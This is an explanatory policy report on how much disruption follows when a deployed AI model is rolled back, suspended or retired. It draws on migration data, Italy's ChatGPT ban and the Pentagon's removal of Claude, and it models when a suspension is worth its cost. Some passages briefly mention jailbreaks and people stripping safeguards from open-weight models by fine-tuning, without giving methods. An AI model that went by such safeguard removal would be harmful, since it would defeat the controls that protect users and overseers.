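# Limiting the damage when a deployed AI model is rolled back or suspended

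## What it means to roll back, suspend or restrict a deployed model

An AI model consists of its weights, which are a very large set of numbers that training produces, and the software that runs them. The company that trains a model and controls access to it is its developer. Most people never deal with the developer directly, but use a product from an application maker, a company or team that builds on the developer's model. The product sends the user's request to the model and shows the answer. A great many products can use the same model at once.

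Developers sometimes have to withdraw a model or an update after release because of a fault or a government order. *M-CARE* (2026) records that OpenAI undid an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025 because of the model's flattery. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that a US order in June 2026 had led the company to disable its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. When a whole model is withdrawn, every product that relies on it stops or changes at the same time.

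The blast radius of rolling back, suspending or restricting a model is the total disruption this causes to everyone who depends on the model. It matters for safety because the people who ought to withdraw a dangerous model may hold back if withdrawing it will do a lot of damage. The size of the blast radius depends heavily on where someone intervenes between the user and the weights.

### From the user to the weights

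When a clerk at an insurance company types a question into a claims assistant, for example, the assistant's software adds a system prompt before sending the question on. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the clerk does not see. The software may also attach notes from earlier sessions and a list of tools, which are functions the model can call while it works, such as a database search. It also specifies which model should answer. The application maker can change any of these additions without asking the developer.

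An edit at this level can make a product worse without changing the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from the company's coding tool, Claude Code. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the tool's system prompt that capped the length of the model's messages. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction on April 20. Other companies' products, which use the same models through Anthropic's programming interface (the API), worked as before.

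Which model an application gets also depends on how its code names the model. If the code names a snapshot (a fixed, dated version), the weights stay the same for as long as anyone serves that version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises this for every model ID. Newer IDs leave out the date but still map to a single snapshot, and any updated version ships under a new ID. If the code names an alias, the application gets whatever model the alias points to that day. In Claude Code, the alias "sonnet" selects the latest Sonnet model. Another alias, "best", includes a crude fallback rule. It selects a Fable model if the user has access to one and otherwise the same model as "opus".

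The request then goes either to the developer's own servers or to a cloud host, a company that rents out computing power and offers access to models on it. Even one host can divide the work with a developer in different ways, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) does with Claude. On the service described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the models, manages usage limits and processes the data, while AWS handles logins and billing. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS does all of this. It keeps the models in accounts that their developers cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. A developer that wants to remove a model from Bedrock presumably needs AWS to switch it off.

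Resellers can also set their own retirement dates. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists October 28, 2025 as the date Claude Sonnet 3.5 was retired on Anthropic's own platforms. The data company Snowflake offered the model to its customers for another five months, until March 31, 2026, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026*.

On the developer's servers, a router assigns the request to a machine, and smaller AI systems called safety classifiers detect and block certain requests or answers. The developer can change the router and classifiers without changing the weights, even when an application maker has specified a snapshot. Anthropic fixes the weights behind a model ID but not the router, the classifiers or the sampling logic that picks each next piece of text. The company describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor, but faults in these components can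 be serious. InfoQ (2025) reports that a routing error in August 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Application makers had nothing to roll back because they didn't control the part of the system that failed.

A developer can release the same model as two products with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners. A developer can therefore sharply restrict one product without restricting the other.

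The weights come last on the path. Only the party that holds them can swap them for another version or stop running them.

### Four ways to take a model back

Rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. A developer can roll back a model for all users, while an application maker can do so for one product by switching to an older snapshot, if a provider still serves it.

Rolling back a simple chatbot may mean changing one line of code. It is harder for an agent, which carries out tasks on its own and may keep a memory between them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what else may have to be restored: the old configuration, the tool versions, the routing, and the memory, if the newer version changed it. If the agent has written to outside systems, someone has to make correcting entries there. Some actions, such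 as emailing a customer, are irreversible. The paper's advice is to identify those actions before switching on the new version and to control them more strictly, which seems right because a rollback only stops the damage from growing.

Suspension cuts off access to a model, temporarily or indefinitely, for some or all users. The developer can suspend a model, and a cloud host can suspend it on a service that the host operates. A government can compel the developer to suspend it. An application maker can stop using the model but can't suspend it for others.

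Capability removal blocks or disables one function while the model stays available. A developer can attempt it with a safety classifier or further training. An application maker can do something similar by removing a tool. For example, a coding assistant that loses its tool for running code can still write programs but cannot run them.

Retirement is a permanent shutdown that the developer announces in advance. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. It may also retire models faster over safety or compliance concerns. After the retirement date, requests to the model fail. At OpenAI, any version that a customer has fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) is shut down with its base model. Hosts that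 run the models themselves, such as Bedrock, set their own retirement dates.

A developer can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models available again. For an application maker, though, retirement and suspension have the same immediate effect, which is that the model stops responding to requests. They differ in how much time the maker has to prepare, and that probably accounts for much of the difference in disruption.

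### Weights that anyone can download

All of this assumes that the weights are on machines that the developer or its partners control. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights are published. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, anyone can download these weights, modify them, share them and run them on a private computer. The developer can take down its download page and stop hosting the model, but it cannot recall the copies that others have made.

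The developer also cannot restrict the copies remotely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that nobody can monitor them centrally and that users can trivially disable any safety tool outside the model. People have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

Even a single organisation can struggle to remove an open-weight model, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from its systems. AWS offers customers controls that block DeepSeek-R1 when staff deploy it through Amazon's managed AI services, but these controls don't block copies that staff have imported themselves or run directly on rented servers.

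An application maker benefits from running its own copy of a model because the developer cannot take that copy away, so a withdrawal does not disrupt the application. However, the developer also cannot correct the copy if the model is dangerous.

### Where the idea of a graded response comes from

In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed that developers prepare a whole range of such measures before they need them. This is the origin of the idea as later sections use it, though the paper has debts of its own. The procedure comes from incident response in cybersecurity, and many of the individual measures come from an earlier catalogue by Shevlane and colleagues (2023). O'Brien and colleagues start from the expectation that tests before release will miss some dangers, and that a model can become more dangerous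 afterwards, for example when users find ways to connect it to new tools. They sort the possible responses, which they call deployment corrections, into five classes:

- Limits on users. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or switches to an allowlist so that only approved customers keep access.
- Limits on frequency. It caps the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of end users, or of applications that anyone may build on the model.
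- Limits on capabilities. It filters outputs, shortens the amount of text the model can take into account at once, stops customers from fine-tuning, or prevents the model from setting its own sub-goals.
- Limits on use cases. It bans high-stakes applications, offers a narrower version of the model, or cuts the model off from tools such as web browsing.
- Shutdown. It pulls the model from the market, powers off the machines, destroys the model and its data, or bars redeployment until an independent review approves it.

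A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, opposition forces use agents built on a model to destabilise a small country's government, and the developer cuts the number of prompts per hour for everyone except approved safety-critical customers such as emergency services. A partial restriction like this works only if the danger cannot spread through the access that remains. In another scenario, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the developer can patch them. The developer considers keeping its approved customers connected, but decides that the attackers could break into those accounts and removes the model for everybody.

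O'Brien and colleagues wanted the narrower options largely because a shutdown is more likely than a targeted limit to break customers' applications. They also warned that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, before much could depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less willing to pull a model once many applications relied on it.

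The paper leaves open who should have the authority to act. It argues that some corrections have to be automatic, because a human reviewer would be too late to stop an answer that explains how to design a pathogen. For other decisions, it gives the example of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

These five classes match the four terms above only roughly. Blocking a group of users is a partial suspension, and filtering outputs is a form of capability removal. The paper does not count rollback as a separate correction and mentions it mostly as a fallback for customers who cannot do without a model. This omission is odd because returning to the previous version is often the mildest response to a bad update. The paper also calls its restrictions "largely unenforceable" for models with open weights. A later paper, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), covers a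 broader set of responses to AI incidents, including apologies, investigations and enforcement actions as well as suspensions and removals.

### Putting a number on the blast radius

O'Brien and colleagues describe the harm to customers in words. A rough formula makes it easier to see where that harm comes from. The one below is this report's own and purely illustrative:

Blast radius = the sum, over all dependants, of (value per hour) × (hours until restored or replaced) × (1 − share a fallback preserves)

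A dependant is any product or organisation that uses the model. A fallback is whatever takes over in the meantime, usually a second model, sometimes a person. Suppose a developer suspends a model that has three dependants, with invented figures:

| Dependant | Value per hour | Hours | Share preserved | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | $10,000 | 10 | 90% | $10,000 |
| Coding tool | $5,000 | 24 | 50% | $60,000 |
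| Clinical system | $2,000 | 240 | 0% | $480,000 |
| Total | | | | $550,000 |

The clinical system has the lowest value per hour but accounts for 87% of the total loss, because it has no fallback and stays down for ten days, perhaps because the hospital has to validate a replacement before doctors may use it. A fallback that preserved half of its value would save $240,000, while a perfect fallback for the chatbot would save $10,000.

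A developer that ranked its customers by revenue would probably protect the chatbot first. It can see how many requests each customer sends, but usually not how long they would need to switch or what would still work in the meantime. Those two factors determine the result here, and only the application makers know them.

The formula treats every hour as equally costly, although a clinic may cope for a morning but not for a week. It also assumes that fallbacks work independently, although a thousand applications switching to the same second model may overload it. Dollars are a poor measure of harm to patients. The formula counts only the cost of withdrawing the model, so even a large total can't justify leaving a dangerous model running without an estimate of the harm that model would do.

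## How organisations come to depend on one model and what removing it costs

In the formula above, the loss depends on how long each dependant needs to restore or replace the model, and on how much a fallback preserves in the meantime. Both depend on what the organisation has built around the model. A company may begin with one line of code that names a model. A year later, its prompts, agents, security approvals and office routines may also depend on that model, and moving each to another model takes a different kind of work.

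### What organisations build around a model

The first kind of dependence is on the model's name, which programmers often type directly into the source code (hard-coding). If the model is withdrawn, someone must find every place where the name appears, change it, test the application and release it again. This can take minutes if the name appears once and the person who wrote the code is still available. Keeping the name in a settings file makes the change easier. So does an abstraction layer, which is software between an application and its models that lets developers change the model in one place.

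Application makers also tune their prompts by trial and error to the model they have, and the resulting prompts may not suit another model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites earlier research in which accuracy fell substantially when people moved prompts between models without re-optimising them. Average benchmark scores can hide such losses, because a new model may match the old one overall while failing on particular questions that the old one got right. Some newer models also return an error if a request sets the length limit in the old way or changes the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. An application that sends such requests won't work again if only the model name is changed.

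Agents add a third layer of dependence. Developers usually tune an agent's tool descriptions, step order and result format to one model's behaviour. Small differences between models also add up over a long task. If a single error spoils a 20-step task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 82% of tasks. A replacement that gets each step right 98% of the time completes only about 67%, even though the two models would look almost equally good on a test of single steps.

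A fine-tuned model is even harder to replace. The extra training changed the weights of one base model, and those changes don't carry over to another. The application maker has to repeat the training on a new base model, which requires the original data and a way to check the result.

Some organisations must also approve a replacement before anyone may use it, which delays the switch even if an engineer can swap the models in an afternoon. New software on the US military's classified networks, for example, has to pass strict security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

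The last layer is staff habits. People who use a model every day learn which prompts go wrong and which answers need a second look. Kahn worries that after a switch they will keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Those with the most elaborate routines have the most to relearn. Staff can also get out of practice at working without any model. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study in which knowledge workers gave up language models for four days, found that gaps opened up in their working practices.

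### What happened when developers retired models

Kim, a researcher at Myongji University in Seoul, studied the layers that show up in code. Programmers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, save their changes as commits, each with a short message. Kim searched for commits made between 2024 and September 2026 whose messages suggested a move away from a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model, and found 22,555 across 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of these commits to an official retirement, including 3,933 that involved models that had already shut down.

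Keyword searches can return false matches, so two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 matched commits. They judged only 62% to be migrations away from a retired model. The others updated a list of models or some documentation, moved an application onto the model instead of off it, or had nothing to do with a migration. False matches were more common before the shutdown dates than after, and Kim adjusted the totals accordingly.

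After this adjustment, about 82% of migrations came after the model had shut down. In the unadjusted data, the figure was 72%, and the median migration came 158 days after the developer's announcement and 39 days after the shutdown. Popular projects were no better prepared than obscure ones.

Of the genuine migrations after shutdown, the two readers classed 40% as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes whose messages mentioned no breakage, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. For most of the late migrations, these labels don't support Kim's description of them as coming "after the application had started failing", so it would be wrong to conclude that 82% of the applications broke. Some of the applications that migrated after shutdown had probably stopped using the model earlier, and others may have had no users. If the 40% holds generally, repairs after shutdown make up about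 a third of all genuine migrations.

In 8% of the genuine migrations, the application hid the error from its users. Typically, code meant to handle temporary faults turned the error into an apologetic chat message or an empty result. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything. Users of such a product cannot tell that the model is gone, and its maker may not find out for weeks.

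The amount of work depended heavily on the kind of application. These are the medians for the 3,931 migrations whose files Kim could retrieve:

| Type of application | Share of migrations | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agents or tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Document retrieval | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

The figure for fine-tuned models comes from only 62 migrations. Among the migrations that the two readers had confirmed as genuine, the three heavier types had medians of 224 to 411 added lines, so the broad pattern holds, although the exact numbers are uncertain. Lines of code are also a poor measure of effort because they leave out retraining and the hours spent testing a new prompt.

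Model names were nearly always hard-coded. Programmers had to edit source code in 94% of migrations, and in about a quarter they had to change the name in three or more files. Only 3% of migrations took place in code that already had an abstraction layer, and those came after the shutdown almost as often as the rest (70% against 72%). Kim concludes that a layer makes the repair smaller but no more timely. The claim about timing seems right, but the claim about size is doubtful, because the median migration added 20 lines where a layer already existed and 8 where there was none. Larger applications are probably more likely to have a layer, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the layer itself affects the size of the repair.

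Few programmers switched providers when a model was retired. Of the 2,236 commits that named a new model, 8% moved to another provider and 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Going through one retirement didn't seem to teach people to act earlier the next time. In the 85 projects that went through two or more, 73% of migrations were late the first time and 73% were late afterwards, although repairs in the later retirements came sooner after the shutdown (a median of 22 days instead of 45). With so few projects, Kim can rule out only a large drop in the share of late migrations.

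### Does longer notice help?

Of the migrations away from Anthropic's models, 89% came late, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. Anthropic gave the shortest notice, mostly 60 to 76 days. OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building assistants, had the most orderly retirement. OpenAI gave a full year's notice before closing it in August 2026, and only 13% of migrations away from it came late.

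Kim estimated with a logistic regression that the odds of a late migration fall by a little over 60% each time the notice period doubles. This is a large effect, but it comes from only 13 retirements, and one of them, the Assistants API, differs greatly from the other twelve. Moving off that API also meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name, which may have made people plan ahead. Among retirements with about six months' notice, the unadjusted share of late migrations ranged from 59% to 97%, and the top of that range was no better than the share for Anthropic's retirements with two months' notice. Longer notice probably helps, but how much is still unclear.

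A firm deadline with short notice seems to concentrate the disruption. In the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1, the number of commits repairing each loss was 25 times the weekly average of the preceding two months. For the Assistants API, the number roughly doubled. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026, and programmers left that model at a nearly constant rate from February to July, with no jump at either date. Kim cannot tell from commits alone whether Google switched the model off gradually or the projects in the sample depended on it less.

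All of these figures describe public code whose developers wrote a message naming the retired model. They leave out abandoned projects and most companies' private systems. A bank with an operations team watching its software would presumably notice a retirement sooner than a student with a weekend project, but it would have more prompts, approvals and staff to move.

### From planned retirement to sudden suspension

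People who miss the notice of a retirement in effect face a sudden suspension, so Kim's late migrations are some evidence of how quickly people recover from one. Only 9% of these migrations came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. These figures almost certainly overstate how long a busy product would stay down, because they mix urgent repairs with changes that nobody was waiting for.

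But a suspension may require more work than these migrations suggest. A six-line change was often enough because a developer that retires a model normally recommends a successor, and most programmers in Kim's data stayed with the same provider. A suspension can remove a model and its closest substitute together, as the US order of June 2026 did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Application makers then all have to adapt to a less similar model in the same week.

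For suspensions without notice, cases in which people lost a model overnight are better evidence than the regression on notice periods. The regression uses the logarithm of the notice period, which is undefined at zero, and every migration is late by definition when there is no notice.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT and other interruptions

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Economists could use the ban as a natural experiment because it affected everyone in Italy from the same day but did not apply in neighbouring countries.

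Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, using data on more than 36,000 people from four working days just before the ban and four just after it. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' output, except that Italians closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or outstanding tasks). About 1.4% of users closed an issue on an average day, and the ban lowered that share by 0.45 percentage points.

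Less experienced users, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky defined as those who had opened an account in 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. For the first two working days of the ban, they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect shrank on the following days. ChatGPT may have been giving these users faulty code that they were slow to recognise, but Kreitmeir and Raschky can't rule out that it had merely been distracting them.

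*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ban until four weeks after it. When Italians lost access, their productivity, measured by combining new projects, commits and proposals to merge code, fell by 6.4%. They also took up new programming languages 8.4% less often. When access came back, discussion and review of other people's code rose by 9.6%.

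Bonabi and colleagues found that less experienced programmers gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT, whereas in the earlier study they did better without it. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the four-day window, which is too short for a cycle of designing, coding and testing. That seems plausible, but the two teams also compared Italy with different countries and measured output differently, so the length of the window may not fully explain the difference.

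Italians could get around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in the days after it, and so did use of the anonymity network Tor. Many employers prohibit such tools on work devices, so people may have used them mostly at home. Rival chatbots were also available, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working. Kreitmeir and Raschky treat their estimates as a lower bound because of the workarounds, while Bonabi and colleagues argue that switching and VPNs made little difference to theirs.

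A loss of 6.4% over four weeks is modest, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a suspension now. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy blocked it, so staff habits around it were still new. The ban closed a website that people consulted while they worked, but it didn't cut off the models inside other companies' products. Of the six layers, it affected little more than staff habits.

Outages provide more recent evidence. *AIDA* (2026) matches a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers with records of automated trading on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and on Base, a second network built on top of it. During hours when OpenAI had an outage, operators on Base directly deployed 24% fewer new programs, though the uncertainty range is wide (1% to 41%). Two days after an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, 12% fewer operators were deploying new trading programs. Bots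 that were already running kept trading as before.

Presumably those bots don't call a language model while they trade, and their owners use one only to write the code. A company that uses a model this way can't release new features during a suspension, but its product stays up. If the product instead sends every customer's question to the model, it stops working during the suspension.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

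The US Defense Department spent most of 2026 removing Claude from its systems because of a contract dispute, not a failure of the model. According to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and wanted to prohibit the use of its tools for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the software for all lawful purposes.

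The military had few alternatives to Claude in place. Claude was the first AI model the Pentagon approved for classified networks, and until shortly before the dispute it was the only large language model publicly known to run there. The military used it mainly to summarise large amounts of unsorted information. Kahn told Scientific American that it worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and had no connection to weapons. In February, before the removal began, an official conceded to Axios that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because other companies' models were behind it in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

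On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to transfer its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. The designation barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude after the six months. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced on March 5 that it had notified the company of the designation, effective immediately.

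Some small companies stopped using Claude for defence work within days. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites an investment firm that told CNBC ten of its start-ups with military customers had done so and were replacing the model. The military could not switch as quickly. US forces used Claude in the war with Iran after the order to phase it out, according to a CBS News report relayed in Ticong's (2026) *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. On March 17, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quoted the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as saying that it would take more than a month just to start the transition in those operations.

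Reuters reported that during the removal, staff who had used Claude to query large data sets in some cases went back to doing this by hand in Microsoft Excel. Programmers lost Claude Code, which many of them had used, and others stood to lose the agents they had built to sift through data. Palantir's Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform, used prompts and workflows that its builders had created with Claude Code. One source said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as replace the model.

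A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models themselves was simple. Approval was expected to take far longer. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

One Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still building workflows with it. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to a competitor and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Keeping Claude easy to restore makes sense if a return is likely, but it means doing less to adapt to the replacement.

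For months, the court cases left it unsettled whether Claude could return. On August 27, a federal judge in California struck down the designation but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). The government had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and a different court was considering that designation. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

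In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). At the end of August it added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On September 10, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He said that the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

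The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to the summary of the BBC's account in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the Pentagon had planned to stop by the end of August but took longer because Claude was built into several systems. The summary gives the delay as about two months, though the dates suggest it was closer to one.

The removal took a little over seven months from Trump's order, much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had mentioned. Either the estimate was too pessimistic or the Pentagon sped up approvals for a project its leaders badly wanted to finish. OpenAI's deal for the classified networks, signed within hours of the blacklisting, must have helped. Michael's 90% is hard to interpret because it could refer to systems, users or tasks, and the last tenth may well have been the hardest. Michael had also led the negotiations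 with Anthropic, so he had good reason to describe the move as a success.

Michael called the transition "great" and said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Models improved a good deal between March and September, so any benefit may have come partly from newer models rather than from the change of supplier. Another official was less happy with the unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, and told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official mainly complained that the platform offered no way to build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This suggests that people missed the agents and connections around a model more than the model itself.

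Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of who was right in the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. The Pentagon now plans to keep several models.

The Pentagon could take seven months to replace Claude because it didn't think the model was dangerous. Its staff could keep using it, even in a war, while they prepared the new one. If they had discovered a serious fault in March, they would have had to choose between running a faulty model for at least another month and doing without one during military operations. Most of the burden in this case was the work of replacing Claude. In an emergency, the military would also have had to cope with a period without a model, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows how much harm that would have done.

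### Removing models that nobody can switch off

Open-weight models are harder to track down, because companies run their own copies. The Pentagon was one customer with one supplier, and it could order its contractors to report where they used Claude. Open-weight models are spread across many companies, some of which may not know that a tool they bought contains one. There is also no shutdown date to force slower companies to replace the old model. However, this lets each company replace its copy when it is ready, which avoids the simultaneous failures that follow when a developer switches off a hosted model.

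## Why dependence deters developers and governments from withdrawing a model

Anyone deciding whether to switch off a hosted model has to weigh almost certain disruption against a harm that may never happen. The disruption grows as more people depend on the model, so justifying it takes stronger evidence of danger.

### When suspension is worth the cost

Let C be the total cost of suspending a model, which is the blast radius in dollars. Let H be the harm that the suspension would avert if the danger is real, and p the probability that it is. On average, the suspension averts p × H of harm, so its expected benefit exceeds its cost when p is greater than C/H.

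If H is $10 billion and C is $1 billion, the threshold is 10%. If better preparation cuts C to $100 million, the threshold falls to 1%. A warning with a 5% chance of being right would then justify a suspension, which it would not have done before.

These are the thresholds for society as a whole. A developer bears only part of the cost and part of the harm. Suppose it bears half of the cost, mostly as lost revenue, but only a tenth of the harm, because most of the victims would be strangers. Its own threshold is then five times as high (all figures are invented):

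| Whose costs and harms count | Cost of suspending | Harm averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| Everyone's, after preparation | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
| The developer's | $500 million | $1 billion | 50% |
| The developer's, after preparation | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |

If the danger is between 10% and 50% likely to be real, an unprepared developer that considers only its own finances keeps the model running, even though suspending it would be better for society.

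The last row depends on preparation reducing the developer's losses as well as everyone else's, which may not happen. If application makers can switch to a competitor's model within minutes, a withdrawal causes less disruption, but the developer may lose more revenue than if its customers couldn't easily leave. Some ways of limiting disruption could therefore make a developer more reluctant to withdraw a model.

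A government whose own agencies rely on a model has the same reasons as any other customer to hesitate before withdrawing it. A government that doesn't use the model may withdraw it too readily, because most of the disruption falls on other people.

### How uncertainty, delay and competition change the result

Nobody knows p precisely. When someone must make a single decision now, a rough estimate of 20% justifies the same action as a precise one. The imprecision matters more when the developer could investigate first.

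Suppose p is 20% and a day of testing would settle whether the danger is real. Suspending at once costs $1 billion. Waiting a day costs $1 billion plus that day's harm, but only if the danger is real. Waiting is therefore better unless more than 40% of the harm would occur that day. If suspension costs only $100 million, the threshold drops to 4%, so the cheaper suspension is, the more often it makes sense to switch the model off before investigating. These figures assume that even a one-day pause incurs the full cost of suspension. It would usually cost less, which strengthens the case for pausing.

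False alarms also do harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that if alerts go off too easily, staff may start to ignore them, and automatic triggers may withdraw a model for no reason. They recommend a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering outputs and a high threshold for a shutdown. This matches the formula, which sets a lower threshold for less disruptive responses.

People can also disagree about how serious a warning is. After the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), Anthropic pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one. The company proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easy it is to find. Such scores might reduce the disagreement, though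 they wouldn't yield a value for p or H.

Delay usually raises C. O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence to worsen as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work, leading customers, shareholders and possibly regulators to resist restrictions more strongly. However, the threshold rises only if C grows faster than H. If the harm comes from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, doubling the number of users roughly doubles both C and H, so the threshold stays about the same. If the harm comes from a handful of attackers, more ordinary users increase C but barely change H. Dependence is therefore a bigger obstacle to dealing with rare, catastrophic misuse than with everyday faults.

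Waiting also reduces the harm a suspension can prevent. Once half of a $10 billion harm has occurred, a suspension can avert at most the other $5 billion. With C at $1 billion, the threshold then doubles to 20%.

Competition makes suspending a model more expensive for its developer because customers who leave may never return. It can also mean that a suspension averts little harm, however dangerous the model is, because attackers may be able to do the same damage with a competitor's model. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. But every developer could make this argument about the others, in which case none would withdraw a model.

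### What a developer stands to lose

O'Brien and colleagues describe in more detail how withdrawing a model harms its developer. The developer's reputation suffers when the withdrawal breaks customers' applications. It loses income during the outage and may lose customers to competitors, especially if the outage is long. It may also face legal claims if its contracts do not clearly allow the withdrawal. ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* reports that some customers asked Anthropic for refunds after the June suspension.

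The paper suggests that developers offer a substitute model, explain the reason for the withdrawal where they can, compensate customers and write licences that permit withdrawal. Compensation may protect the developer's reputation, but it also moves some of the cost from customers to the developer, which raises its private threshold for withdrawing the model. Contracts can settle who is liable, but a customer who ignores a clause requiring a backup system still has no backup when the model goes down.

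Competition also discourages withdrawal. A cautious developer that withdraws a model loses customers to less cautious ones, at least until one of them has a serious incident of its own. A developer may also expect open-weight models to reach the same capabilities soon, in which case withdrawing its model would only delay their spread. And competition may push developers to play down risks before release, which leaves more problems to fix afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues regard the evidence on this last point as mixed, because some companies have rushed products out while others say they have delayed a release for safety tests.

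The disincentives can do damage long before an emergency. A developer that doesn't expect to restrict its model may not build the tools to do so, or may set too high a threshold for using them. If a dangerous fault then appears, suspending the model is slower and more expensive than it needed to be.

These are predictions from 2023, and O'Brien and colleagues have little data to test them. The withdrawals of Tay after 16 hours and Galactica after three days fit the prediction that developers act quickly when little depends on a model. But Tay's toxic messages and Galactica's made-up answers were also public and embarrassing, so leaving either model online would have hurt its developer. Two cases aren't enough to tell whether low dependence or embarrassment led to the quick withdrawals.

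### Collingridge's dilemma of control

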